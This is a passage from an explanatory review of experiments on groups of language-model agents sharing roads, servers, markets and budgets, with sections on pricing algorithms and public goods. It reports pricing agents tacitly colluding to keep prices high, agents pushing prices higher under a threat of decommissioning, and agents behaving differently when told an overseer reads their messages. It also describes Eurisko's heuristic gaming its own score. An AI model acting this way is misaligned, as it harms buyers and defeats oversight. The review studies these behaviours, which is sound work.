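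Ezaki and colleagues also simulated conventional learning programs, which tend to pick the road they estimate to be faster. When these programs had only their own experience, they stayed near an even split between the roads. When all of them saw the same travel times, they oscillated, and the busier road's average share rose from 56 to 94 per cent. The early prediction therefore held for these programs, but the shared travel times made the language-model agents steadier.

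The warning had a similar but smaller effect on other models. It added about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 minutes for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and neither model locked onto one road. GPT-5.4 mini stopped locking when it reasoned before answering, but the newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, locked in all ten of its runs, including the five with only the tip, so more reasoning does not reliably prevent locking. The prompts may have made second-guessing more likely, because they all told agents to consider how others might react.

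People did much better at the game. Twelve groups of 20 people averaged 62 minutes whether they received the travel times or the warning, about the same as if they had flipped coins. Some people consistently took the road that had been emptier the day before, and others consistently avoided it. People differed in these habits about three times as much as identical choosers would by chance, whereas the GPT agents differed hardly more than chance. This fits what Waldspurger and colleagues suspected about human variety, although the experiment did not isolate variety as the cause. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, all given the warning, the people learned to take the road that the agents avoided, and averaged 44 minutes to the agents' 80.

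### Crowding at the bar

In the El Farol bar problem, people decide whether to go to a bar that is worth visiting only if it isn't too full. Its simplified form, the minority game, rewards players who make the less popular choice. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had groups of three or four language-model agents play over 30 to 100 rounds. With four agents and two places, groups of larger models exceeded capacity in 72.5 per cent of rounds and groups of smaller models in 53.8 per cent. Four agents choosing by coin flip would exceed it in 31.25 per cent.

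The gap between large and small models may not be real, because the runs also differed in other ways, such as the personalities assigned in the prompts. Constant overcrowding is also different from oscillation. The most common type of agent asked for a place in about 85 per cent of rounds and rarely got one. With three agents and one place, overcrowding ranged from 25 per cent of rounds when all the prompts described a cautious character to 89 per cent when they described an optimist. The agents mostly failed because they asked for a place too often. Takata and colleagues got a milder result with 20 agents that could talk to each other. Mori and Johnson describe attendance in that experiment as fluctuating slightly above capacity.

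Seeing more of what others do can make crowding worse. Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, ran six games with ten copies of a small open model, Qwen2.5 7B, and varied how many of its peers' past choices each agent could see. More visibility tended to raise the group's payoff or leave it unchanged in games where agreement helps everyone, but tended to lower the payoff in the El Farol game. Shared observations correlate the agents' choices, which is harmful when the group needs to spread out. Whether larger models react the same way remains untested.

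### When the report is out of date

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, by Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), comes closest to a direct test of delay. Sixteen agents each have four rounds to complete one job. Server A can handle six jobs per round and server B can handle two. Every agent reads a report of each server's capacity from two rounds earlier.

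In a control version, both servers worked throughout, so the old report was still correct. Twelve groups of 16 agents, running on GPT-6 Luna, also saw how many requests each server had received and rejected in the previous round. In every one of these groups, all 16 agents first chose A, the ten that A rejected all moved to B, and the eight still waiting then all moved back to A. These groups needed four rounds for work that the two servers could have finished in two. Groups that did not see the request counts finished sooner because their rejected agents mostly tried A again instead of all moving to B.

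In the main version, A broke down and recovered, but the report still listed it as unavailable. This old information led agents to leave working capacity unused. After a scripted start in which nobody had tried A, agents given either the basic instructions or a reminder of the rules chose A in none of 1,152 decisions. Describing how A might recover helped a great deal. In one set-up, 69 extra words cut the share of missed deadlines from 61 to 7 per cent.

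Once agents learned that another agent had succeeded at A, they had proof that it was working again, but they still had to divide the jobs between the two servers. In the final round, nine jobs remained, and the servers could complete eight of them if the agents split up well. If each agent had independently chosen A with a probability of 74 per cent, they would have completed 7.4 jobs on average. Instead, nearly all agents running on four of the five models tested chose A, leaving B idle, and completed about six. Agents running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose B too often and completed 4.9. With six jobs waiting instead of nine, A had room for them all, so sending every job there did no harm.

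Ezaki and colleagues also tried a report only one round old. News of a success at A then changed fewer choices, since the ordinary report already showed the recovery. But four rounds are too few to show whether a swing would persist. No experiment appears to have varied the age of information over long runs of language-model agents, so the delay at which they would start to oscillate is unknown.

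In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), agents working for different users shared a computing budget and could exchange messages. The agents did not oscillate, but teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved only 30 per cent of the best possible result, compared with 64 per cent for a single agent serving all the users. Inaction was a common problem. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. Adding an agent to direct the others improved results at every team size.

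### How alike are different models?

Researchers can now test the 1992 worry about uniform programs. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave people and 16 language models tasks such as naming a city. In one version, they rewarded a player for giving a different answer from an unseen partner of the same kind. Two people gave the same answer 3.5 per cent of the time, and two copies of the same model did so 27 per cent of the time. The models often explained correctly that they should choose something obscure, but two copies could still choose the same obscure answer. Copies matched less often when told to write a long list and pick from it at random. Pairs of different models matched less often than copies did, but more often than people.

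Models also make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people. Averaging three forecasters with equally large errors removes about 15 per cent of the error variance when the correlation is 0.77, compared with 53 per cent when it is 0.2. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that accurate models make more similar errors, as do models from the same developer, so better models may provide less of the independent noise that steadies a population.

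Evidence that mixing models helps is weak. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) simulated a freight market in which 50 shipper agents chose among 20 carriers for 30 days. On the first day, one carrier attracted up to 76 per cent of requests. From a fixed sample of carriers, GPT, Claude and Gemini all chose the same one most often. Splitting the shippers across the three models had no clear effect on market concentration. Showing each carrier's remaining capacity reduced concentration by a third and doubled the shippers' surplus. Rising prices at crowded carriers also spread demand over time.

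Johnson (2026) reports in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* that diversity can even do harm. Seven very small models competed for a resource. When it could serve fewer than about half of them, mixed models that learned from rewards overloaded it more often than a baseline meant to represent identical models. When it could serve more, they overloaded it less often. But the baseline was calculated as if each model flipped an independent coin, and real copies of one model may not behave that way. Among the populations that learned, the one made up of identical models did worst when the resource was scarce, but that result was also calculated. The experiment therefore cannot show how a mixed group compares with real copies of a single model.

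Varying what agents see may be more effective than varying the models. In the road game, groups of 20 GPT agents averaged 71 minutes when all saw yesterday's travel times and 95 when all received the warning. When five received the warning and the other fifteen saw the times, the average fell to 65 because the two groups tended towards opposite choices. The format of the information can also matter. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), agents on a circle could move forwards, move back or stay. GPT agents gathered at one point when they read a numerical summary of the others' positions but not when they read a histogram. Claude agents did the reverse when each move was large.

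The two-server experiment provides the clearest evidence that independent variation helps. Ezaki and colleagues added a random number to each agent's prompt without saying what it was for. When the nine agents in a group had different numbers, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini groups each completed an average of 7.25 jobs. When all nine had the same number, the average fell to 5.12 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 5.50 for Gemini, although the overall share of requests sent to A barely changed. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna barely used the numbers and kept crowding onto A.

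## Do automated sellers fight price wars or keep prices high?

The IBM group expected pricebots to fight price wars, but its simulations also produced high prices without any agreement among the sellers. Kephart and colleagues got both results in the same market by changing the rule that sellers used to set prices. Later experiments with language-model agents found that two copies of the same model may either compete or keep prices high, depending on what each seller can see.

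### Five sellers and three pricing rules

In the IBM model, five sellers offer the same product, such as a particular book, which costs them nothing to supply. The buyers' maximum prices are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a fraction 1 − p of buyers will accept a price of p. A quarter of the buyers check one seller at random, a quarter compare two, and half compare all five, as a shopbot would. Each buyer then buys from the cheapest seller they checked, unless its price is above their maximum.

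A monopolist would earn p(1 − p) per buyer, which is highest at p = 0.5. If all five sellers charged this monopoly price, they would split 0.25 per buyer and earn 0.05 each, the most they could each earn by all charging the same price.

Sellers change their prices one at a time, at random moments. Kephart and colleagues compared three rules:

- A game-theoretic seller draws a random price from a particular distribution. If all sellers use that distribution, none can do better with another. The rule needs information about the buyers but not about rivals' current prices.
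- A myopic best-response seller looks up its rivals' prices and charges whatever earns most at that moment, as if the rivals would never react.
- A derivative follower needs no information about anyone else. It keeps moving its price in one direction until its profit falls, then reverses.

| Rule used by all five sellers | Average profit per seller | Share of the 0.05 maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Game-theoretic | 0.0129 | 26% |
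| Myopic best response | 0.0337 | 67% |
| Derivative follower | 0.0387 | 77% |

The sellers with the least information earned the most. The game-theoretic sellers did worst because they clustered at low prices to avoid being undercut. Their average profit can be calculated from the highest price, 0.5, because in equilibrium every price in the distribution must earn the same on average. At that price, a seller is the most expensive and sells only to its share of the buyers who check a single price. That share is 5 per cent of all buyers, so the profit is 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125.

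### The price-war cycle

Five myopic sellers undercut one another down to a floor, jumped back to a high price and started again. To find the floor, compare the cheapest seller with the most expensive. The cheapest gets 5 per cent of buyers from those who check one price, 10 per cent from those who compare two, and all of the 50 per cent who compare everything. That makes 65 per cent. The most expensive gets only the first 5 per cent, but can charge them 0.5. Undercutting stops paying when

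0.65 × p(1 − p) = 0.05 × 0.25

which gives p = 0.0196, the floor that Kephart and colleagues report. (Their text puts the undercutter's share at 80 per cent, but that would put the floor at 0.0159.) The next seller to reprice then jumps to 0.5. The others follow it up, and undercutting resumes.

If the price falls evenly from 0.5 to the floor, p(1 − p) averages 0.173, or about 0.035 per seller, close to the simulated 0.0337. So the price wars cost the sellers only about a third of what they could have earned by all charging 0.5.

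The jump depends on buyers who check only one price. Without them, the most expensive seller would sell nothing, so a myopic seller would have no reason to raise its price, and prices would stay near cost.

Derivative followers can also start price wars, but these soon die out. Greenwald and Kephart (1999), in *Shopbots and Pricebots*, studied them in a slightly different market, where every buyer would pay up to 1, supplying the good cost 0.5, and three quarters of buyers compared all prices. A seller that cut its price without getting below its rival lost profit, so it raised its price again. The rival could then raise its own. In a longer version with the same title, they add that when two sellers keep undercutting each other, each holds the buyers who compare prices for about half the time. Their market shares stay the same, so their profit depends mainly on price, and a higher price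 earns more.

These sellers earned 0.084 each, against a maximum of 0.10. Greenwald and Kephart called this tacit collusion, in which sellers hold prices above the competitive level without any agreement. They noted that sellers who never communicate do nothing illegal.

### Which rule would take over?

Derivative followers do well only among themselves. In the 2000 model, five derivative followers earned 0.0387 each. When one of them was replaced by a myopic seller, that seller earned 0.0690 and the other four earned 0.0225 each. Any seller free to choose its rule would therefore switch to the myopic one. If all five switched, each would earn 0.0337, less than at the start, but a seller that switched back alone would earn only 0.0136. Kephart and colleagues therefore expected price wars to prevail, though they noted that the myopic rule needs detailed information about buyers, which few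 sellers have.

One seller that ignores its rivals can leave every seller worse off. When a game-theoretic seller joined four myopic ones, it earned only 0.0119, and their profit halved to 0.0169.

In the longer paper, a myopic seller that repriced five times as often as its four rivals earned 0.111 to their 0.035, because it undercut others far more often than they undercut it. Greenwald and Kephart expected an arms race in repricing, with much of the load falling on shopbots. If a bookseller asked a shopbot to compare prices for a million titles a day, and each comparison took 20 seconds, the shopbot would have about 230 requests running at any moment, none of which would earn it a commission or an advertising view. The IBM researchers proposed that shopbots charge for price information.

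### Quality, niches and buyers who change their habits

Price wars became more complicated when buyers also cared about quality. In Sairamesh and Kephart's model, five myopic sellers had fixed qualities of 1.0, 0.9, 0.5, 0.35 and 0.25. At first the top two fought a price war with each other, and so did the next two. Then the top two suddenly cut their prices far enough to compete with the 0.5 seller, and the 0.35 seller cut its price to compete with the 0.25 seller. The sequence eventually repeated. When sellers could change quality as well as price, quality sometimes cycled too.

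Cycles can also harm buyers, even while prices are falling. Kephart and colleagues simulated brokers that chose which categories of news articles to resell. When all categories were equally popular and handling articles was costly enough, each broker settled on one category and the price war ended. When some categories were more popular, brokers abandoned their own to compete for the best one, and readers of the others had nobody to buy from. Brokers that considered only a few options at a time, mostly close to their current one, could stay in separate niches for long periods before competition broke out again.

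Buyers' habits can cycle as well. If many buyers compare prices, sellers keep prices low and close together, so comparing saves little and fewer buyers do it. Prices then spread out, and comparing becomes worthwhile again. In one simulation that charged buyers for price quotes, the proportions of buyers who collected one, two or three quotes never settled.

### Sellers that look ahead

A seller might avoid undercutting if it could foresee retaliation. The IBM group, which included Gerry Tesauro, tested this with Q-learning, the method of estimating long-term rewards that Itkin's simulated agents also used.

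Against one myopic rival, a Q-learning seller undercut until the price reached 0.196, then cut its price straight to 0.037. The rival then earned more by raising its price to 0.5, so the Q-learner had skipped the least profitable part of the price war. The Q-learner's average profit rose from 0.0892 to 0.1089, and its rival's rose to 0.1076.

Two sellers using Q-learning had a much shorter price war when they put enough weight on future profit. One dropped its price early, the other jumped back to 0.5, and the price never fell below 0.44. Their profits of 0.1254 and 0.1171 added up to 97 per cent of a monopolist's profit.

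The IBM group foresaw tacit collusion. They observed it in two of their kinds of pricebot and named it in 1999, but they saw it mainly as relief from price wars. In the conclusions of the 2000 paper, they mention that low prices hurt the myopic sellers, but not that near-monopoly prices would hurt buyers. They also had no practical way to extend the method beyond two sellers, because the learner's table needed an entry for every combination of prices.

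Other learning methods led to competition. Greenwald and Kephart tested sellers that learn to avoid regret, meaning that in hindsight they could not have earned much more by following some simple alternative. With two sellers of one type, prices cycled between the monopoly price and the floor, while with two sellers of a stricter type, they settled into the game-theoretic distribution of prices.

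### Pricing programs in real markets

The online bookseller Books.com was already using a pricebot in 1999. When a customer asked about a book, the program looked up its price at Amazon, Borders and Barnes & Noble and undercut the lowest, typically by 1 per cent of the retail price.

A price cycle much like the one in the IBM model has since appeared on Amazon's marketplace, where many independent sellers use repricing software. The economist Leon Musolff found that some sellers' programs undercut rivals but periodically reset to a high price, which encourages the rivals to raise theirs. The reset works like the jump in the IBM model, but these sellers use it deliberately to escape the price war.

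Repricing speed affects prices in real markets too, though not quite as the IBM group expected. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) tracked allergy drug prices at five large online retailers in the United States. Retailers that could reprice more often charged less. Slower retailers knew that the faster ones would undercut any price they set, so they had little reason to set a low one. Prices can therefore stay above the competitive level without a price war or an agreement between sellers.

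Evidence from fuel retailing points more towards tacit collusion. Assad and colleagues (2024) studied pricing software at German petrol stations. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) summarises the study as finding that margins rose only where all local competitors had adopted such software. If the software had raised margins simply by better estimating what drivers would pay, a station should have gained from it even if its competitors had not adopted it.

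### Why a seller might not undercut

Most later experiments use a test market from a 2020 study of Q-learning by Calvano and colleagues. Supply costs 1 per unit, and the two products differ a little, so a lower price attracts many of the rival's customers but not all. If the sellers charge p₁ and p₂, seller 1's share of potential buyers is

e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

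where the final 1 stands for the option of buying nothing. The competitive price is 1.47. If both charge it, neither can gain in a single round by changing its price. The monopoly price, which maximises their combined profit, is 1.92.

Each seller earns 0.22 per potential buyer at the competitive price and 0.34 at the monopoly price of 1.92. If one seller cuts its price to 1.66 while its rival stays at 1.92, it earns 0.41. If the rival responds by returning to the competitive price for good, the seller that undercut has gained 0.07 once and loses 0.11 in every later round. Undercutting is then a mistake for any seller that values the next round's profit at more than about 39 per cent of this round's.

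The threat works only if the rival notices the price cut. Keppo and colleagues analyse a seller that detects a cut with some probability. With the figures above, a one-in-ten chance of detection would raise the threshold from 39 to 87 per cent.

Calvano and colleagues found that Q-learning sellers could learn to hold prices above the competitive level without communicating. But the sellers needed very long training, and later work showed that the result was sensitive to how they explored and to other settings. Language models removed the need for training in each market. In the first study of language models as sellers, Fish and colleagues put pairs of GPT-4 agents in the same market for 300 rounds. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes that study and repeats it with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1.

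Fish and colleagues used two prompts that asked for the highest long-run profit and did not mention collusion. The first added that the agent should not do anything to undermine profitability, and the second added that undercutting a competitor usually leads to more sales. Prices ended above the competitive level under both prompts, but they were much higher under the first. To see whether the agents' reasoning affected prices, the researchers reset finished runs to an earlier round and replaced an agent's notes with worries about a price war, and that agent's prices went up.

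DeepSeek-V3.1 colluded less. In Garra's runs, 76 per cent of pairs given the first prompt ended above the competitive price, compared with 29 per cent given the second. The average price under the second prompt was slightly below the competitive price.

### Differences between sellers

Two sellers rarely share the same model, goals and data in practice. Keppo and colleagues varied these one at a time, using a 32-billion-parameter open model, a smaller relative of DeepSeek-R1. Each agent saw its own sales and profit and, usually, its rival's past prices, but not the demand formula. The prompt also said how much to value future profit. There were ten runs of each version:

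| Pair of sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 22% |
| Both caring only about the current round | 1.47 | about 0% |
| One of each | 1.62 | 10% |
| Both patient, one unable to see its rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| Both patient, one with a smaller model | 1.78 | 21% |
| One patient, one Q-learner that had stopped learning | 1.51 | 2% |
| One patient, one Q-learner still learning | 1.58 | 8% |

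Differences in patience or information lowered prices, as the theory predicts. A difference in model size hardly mattered. The larger model kept its price fairly steady, and the smaller one gradually followed. The Q-learners had trained against each other before competing with the language model, and they did not respond to its attempts to keep prices high.

Keppo and colleagues also found that four or five sellers colluded less than two, but their comparison exaggerates the fall. They measured every group against the two-seller competitive price of 1.47, although that price falls as sellers join. Solving the market's equations for each number of sellers gives a fairer comparison:

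| Sellers | Price reached | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Distance from competitive to monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 73% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 100% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 42% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 26% |

Three sellers reached the full monopoly price. Five sellers never settled on a common price within 1,000 rounds, but even the cheapest charged 15 per cent more than the competitive price, rather than the reported 3 per cent.

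The results for GPT-5-mini are another reason to doubt that collusion is fragile. Two patient copies charged an average of 2.31, well above even the monopoly price. The average fell to 2.00 when one copy was made impatient, and to 2.09 when one couldn't see its rival's prices. Keppo and colleagues interpret these falls as weaker collusion. But if both sellers charged 2.31, they would lose so many buyers that each would earn only 0.24, little more than under competition. If both charged 2.00, each would earn 0.33, almost the maximum, so the differences between the sellers moved the average price closer to the level that a well-run cartel would choose.

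Most of these runs also stopped once prices had stayed within 5 per cent of each other for 100 rounds, so the results would not include any price war that started later.

### What the seller can see

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) used a harsher market in *How language model agents reshape price competition*. The products are identical, the cheapest seller gets every buyer, and sellers tied for the lowest price split the buyers. Supply costs 0.10 and buyers pay at most 0.36. With two sellers, competition should bring the price down to between 0.10 and about 0.13.

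Conventional learning programs mostly settled on competitive prices. Bichler and colleagues paired seven kinds in every combination, including with themselves, for ten million rounds. Prices became competitive in 20 of the 21 combinations without UCB, a method that favours options it has tried less often. Two copies of UCB stayed near the maximum price. PPO, a method that learns to maximise total reward over time, became competitive in five of its seven pairings, so planning for future profit did not by itself lead to high prices. Learning was slow, typically taking about 600,000 rounds when neither program could use its rival's prices.

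Language-model sellers behaved differently depending on how the researchers connected them to the market. In one design, Gemini 3 Flash set a price every round after reading a full record of recent rounds, including its rival's prices. Two such sellers kept prices high, leaving buyers 15 per cent of the gains from trade. In another design, the same model saw only a summary of its own results and, every 25 rounds, set the odds of charging each of 21 prices. Two of these sellers competed on price, and buyers got 95 per cent of the gains.

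To find out which difference mattered, Bichler and colleagues changed one feature at a time in the market with differing products, running each version five times. Asking for odds instead of a single price left prices at the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's prices, or replacing the full record with a summary, roughly halved the gap between the sellers' prices and the competitive price.

The agents' notes also changed with the information. With full records and visible rival prices, the agents discussed the rival in at least 96 per cent of their notes, often in terms of avoiding a price war. With summaries and hidden prices, they did so in at most 6 per cent, and wrote instead about which of their own prices had sold well. This resembles how derivative followers work, yet it led to low prices here. One likely reason is that an IBM seller that priced too high still sold to buyers who had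 not looked elsewhere, while a seller here that did the same sold nothing.

An owner may profit from a language-model seller even when prices stay low. Over 2,000 rounds against four kinds of conventional learner, the summary-reading agent took 71 to 72 per cent of all profit, mainly by undercutting them while they were still experimenting. It found profitable prices much faster than they did. But a faster learner can outearn a language-model seller. In one run, the record-reading agent faced a program that could work out from its rival's price what every other price would have earned. The program kept its price just below the agent's and took 71 per cent of the profit. After about 200 rounds, the agent stopped trying to keep the price high.

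### Warnings, penalties and new competitors

Instructions can greatly change prices, at least for some models. When Keppo and colleagues told two patient GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, the average price fell from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above cost. They point out that a company has little incentive to add such an instruction, and that an outsider would find it hard to check whether it had.

Garra tested three remedies on DeepSeek-V3.1, with seven runs for each prompt:

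| Remedy | Price, "protect profitability" prompt | Price, "undercutting sells more" prompt | Competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.40 | 1.47 |
| Warning that a regulator is watching | 1.58 | 1.45 | 1.47 |
| Expected damages deducted from profit | 1.51 | 1.43 | 1.47 |
| Third seller with random prices | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.38 |

The damages grew with the size and duration of the overcharge. The agents had no description of the rule, only results showing that high prices earned less than before, so this remedy does not depend on a model following a warning. But the regulator must be able to estimate the competitive price.

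Adding the random seller worked best, whereas adding a third language model in Keppo and colleagues' experiment raised prices to the monopoly level. The experiments used different models and prompts, but they also added different kinds of sellers. A language model can learn to go along with high prices, while a seller that picks its prices at random will not respond to rewards or threats. The game-theoretic seller that disrupted the IBM market did not respond to them either.

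Sellers that can message each other directly can also make open agreements. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025), five sellers and five buyers traded a metal over 30 rounds. Each lot was worth 80 dollars to a seller and 100 to a buyer. When GPT-4.1 sellers could message each other, they asked for higher prices, and their prices moved closer together. Trades averaged 90.52 dollars with messages and 87.71 without, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

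Agrawal and colleagues treat 90 dollars, the midpoint, as the competitive price. But with equal numbers of identical buyers and sellers, any price from 80 to 100 would clear the market, so a price above 90 does not prove collusion. Lost sales are better evidence that sellers were holding out for higher prices. When a fictional chief executive sent a message threatening to decommission sellers with poor margins, the average price rose to 96.26 dollars. Total profit fell from 451 dollars to 378, which implies that roughly 23 lots were sold instead of 43. Telling sellers that an overseer was reading their messages lowered the average price to 86.24 dollars, but made almost no difference when the chief executive's threat was also present.

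### When the cycles return

Price cycles reappeared when Bichler and colleagues mixed language-model sellers of different designs. They ran each combination only once, for 300 rounds, so the results show that these cycles can occur but not how often they do.

In one run, a seller that read the full record competed with a rival that read summaries and could not see the first seller's price. The first seller repeatedly returned to a price near the maximum. The rival learned that it could sell just below that price, and raised its own price as the first seller's rose. The first seller occasionally cut its price to win back buyers, then raised it again. The average price in the last 100 rounds was 0.26, twice the top of the competitive range, and the rival earned 71 per cent of the profit.

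These cycles look like the IBM price wars but have a different cause. A myopic seller in the IBM model raised its price to 0.5 because it could immediately earn more from buyers who had checked only one price. Bichler and colleagues' market has no such buyers, so the seller that raises its price first earns nothing until its rival follows. Raising the price makes sense only if it leads to higher earnings in later rounds, much like the resets on Amazon or the early price cuts of the IBM Q-learners. Sellers that plan for later rounds can cycle without their prices ever reaching the floor.

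When the summary-reading seller could see its rival's prices, the cycle disappeared. The first seller stayed at the maximum of 0.36 for the last 100 rounds. The second matched it two thirds of the time and otherwise went one step lower, taking the whole market in those rounds. Together they earned 98 per cent of a monopolist's profit.

The evidence suggests that automated sellers compete on price when they ignore one another's reactions or have little reason to care about later rounds. They tend to collude tacitly when they can see each other's prices, value future profit and expect a price cut to bring retaliation. Price cycles require something that pushes prices back up, either buyers who do not compare prices or a seller willing to lose sales for a while to lead the others up. The IBM group identified the first cause in its myopic sellers and came close to the second with its Q-learners,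 but it wrongly expected price wars to prevail in most cases.

The number of sellers does not determine whether they fight price wars or keep prices high. Three record-reading agents repeatedly cut their prices towards the competitive level and then reset them, while four held the maximum price from round 74 onwards. But when two record-reading agents shared a market with one summary-reading agent, they undercut each other until the price was close to the competitive level.

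## Do software agents exhaust shared resources, and does ownership prevent it?

A price can ration only what somebody owns and sells, but programs also share things that nobody sells, such as a team's pool of computing credits or the work of checking that a finished system is safe. In experiments from 2026, groups of language-model agents often managed such things worse than a single agent did. They spent shared budgets on jobs that never finished and left common tasks undone. Putting one agent in charge often helped. Miller and Drexler proposed in 1988 to give the resource an owner who charges for it, but this remains almost untested on language-model agents.

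### Free riding and the size of the group

A public good benefits everyone in a group, whether or not they helped to produce it. Huberman and Glance, in *Diversity and Collective Action*, analysed groups whose members repeatedly decide whether to contribute to a shared good. Each contribution costs its maker c and produces a benefit b, which all n members share equally. If n_c members contribute, each contributor's payoff is

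b × n_c / n − c

and everyone else gets b × n_c / n. The group faces a dilemma when b > c > b/n. Each contribution then produces more than it costs, but the contributor gets back less than it paid.

With b = 2.5, c = 1 and ten members, each member gains 1.5 if all contribute. A member that stops contributing saves 1 and loses only 0.25, so its payoff rises to 2.25 while the others' falls to 1.25. Every member faces the same choice, and if all stop, they get nothing.

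In a group that stays together, members with bandwagon expectations may still contribute, because they think that others will imitate them. They expect less influence in a larger group. In *Beliefs and Cooperation*, Huberman and Glance compare this with a student who might skip a lecture for 500 people but not a seminar for ten. A member then contributes if the share of members it sees contributing is above

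f_crit = (nc − b) / (Hα(b − c))

where α is how often members reconsider and H, the horizon, is roughly how long they expect the group to last.

With a horizon of 50, α = 1 and the same costs and benefits, this threshold is (n − 2.5)/75. It is 10 per cent in a group of 10, so a single contributor is enough to persuade the rest. It is 50 per cent in a group of 40 and 99 per cent in a group of 77. In any larger group, members stop contributing even if everyone has contributed so far. In groups of between 10 and 77, the outcome depends on how the group started, although errors in what members observe can eventually move the group from one state to the other.

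A group that has grown too large may take a long time to fail. In one simulation, Huberman and Glance merged two groups of six that had been contributing steadily. The members had a horizon of 9.5, so the merger raised their threshold from 25 to 67 per cent. The merged group contributed for almost 4,000 time steps, then suddenly collapsed. Over further runs, the collapse took about 5,000 steps on average. Variety can steady agents that crowd a resource, but here slight differences in members' thresholds cut the average to about 1,300 steps.

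These members have separate interests, but Hogg argued that limited information can cause the same problem in a system designed for a single overall goal. Suppose that ten programs are searching for a solution together. A program can spend a minute describing a dead end it has found, which saves the group two and a half minutes in total, or 15 seconds per program. If it can measure only its own progress, it will calculate that sharing takes a minute and saves 15 seconds, so it won't share, even though its designer meant it to serve the group.

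### Parasites

Programs can also take too much of a resource. A round-robin scheduler gives each process on a computer a short turn at the processor in rotation. If ten users run one process each, each user gets 10 per cent of the processor's time. If one of them splits a job into ten processes, the rotation contains 19 processes, and that user gets 53 per cent. If everyone does the same, each user gets 10 per cent again, but the computer now has 100 processes to manage.

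Gunther (2000), in *Solaris System Resource Manager*, describes this loophole, which favors users who run many short processes. He notes that it isn't a defect, because the same scheduler property gives interactive users a quick response. A scheduler can close the loophole by dividing time first among users and then among each user's processes. Charging for processor time would also work, since ten copies of a process that share one budget can buy no more time than a single process with that budget. Drexler and Miller (1988), in *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management*, proposed scheduling by auction.

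Miller and Drexler (1988), in *Comparative Ecology*, describe Eurisko, an artificial-intelligence program by Douglas Lenat that explored subjects such as war games and chip design. Eurisko used heuristics, or rules of thumb, some of which created and judged other heuristics. Each heuristic had a score for "interestingness", and a higher score brought more processing time. During one run, a heuristic reached the maximum score by listing itself as a creator of whatever the others had judged interesting. Miller and Drexler compare such heuristics to parasites, which consume resources and return nothing of value.

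Lenat adjusted the heuristics by hand and moved some of the judges to a protected level that Eurisko could not alter. Miller and Drexler objected that this works only if every heuristic that awards scores is protected, which would stop a large part of the program from improving. Forbidding heuristics to reward themselves would not be enough either, because a heuristic could pass some of its processing time to a judge that gave it high scores, and so increase that judge's influence. Miller and Drexler saw this as a tragedy of the commons, because a heuristic gave up nothing when it awarded a score, while other heuristics lost the processing time that the score claimed.

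Their remedy was a currency that the heuristics could spend but not create. Suppose two heuristics have 100 units between them. Each round, they pay each other 10 units for praise, and each pays 1 unit for processing. The payments for praise cancel out, but processing uses up 2 units per round, so the pair runs out of money after 50 rounds unless somebody else pays them. The same would happen to a ring of any size, and nobody would have to detect the ring or understand what it was doing.

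### The direct market

Miller and Drexler expected such a currency to help successful programs spread as well as remove parasites. In a human market, a good business method makes money for the firm that uses it, but the method itself owns nothing and is hard to copy exactly. In what they called a direct market, a successful program would own its earnings. It would buy more processing power, make copies of itself with small variations, and pay some of its earnings to the programs that had created it. They predicted that the programs that spread would be "productive and wary", because customers would learn to avoid cheats.

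Miller and Drexler drew on Robert Axelrod's tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two programs each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The winner of both tournaments, Tit for Tat, cooperates at first and then copies its opponent's last move. Miller and Drexler simulated a population in which programs with more points had more descendants. Programs that always defected multiplied while they could exploit programs that always cooperated. As those cooperators became rare, the defectors died out and Tit for Tat took over.

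Miller and Drexler wrote that "no commons seem needed in computational ecosystems", because processor time, memory and communication capacity can all have owners. They conceded that fraud, monopolies, economy-wide slumps and public goods would remain problems. They considered true public goods an intractable problem for a market, but had seen no strong example in computing. *Markets and Computation* expresses less confidence, and mentions that public-goods problems could destabilise its own initial strategies for allocating processor time and memory.

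A fixed supply of money ensures that a program goes broke if nobody pays it, but it doesn't ensure that every program with paying customers is useful, especially when customers can't easily measure value. Unlike Axelrod's programs, which competed for a known number of points, programs in a market compete for whatever buyers reward, which may be a persuasive description. If buyers can't trace who contributed what, a program like Eurisko's parasite could collect royalties for work it did not do.

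Miller and Drexler recognised part of this problem when they wrote that eliminating fraud would require understanding every promise programs could make to one another. They relied on competition and reputation services to limit fraud. These should work well for a table-lookup program, because customers can check and time its answers, but they will work less well for a program that promises safety, because its failures may be rare or appear only after the sale.

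### Teams with a single goal

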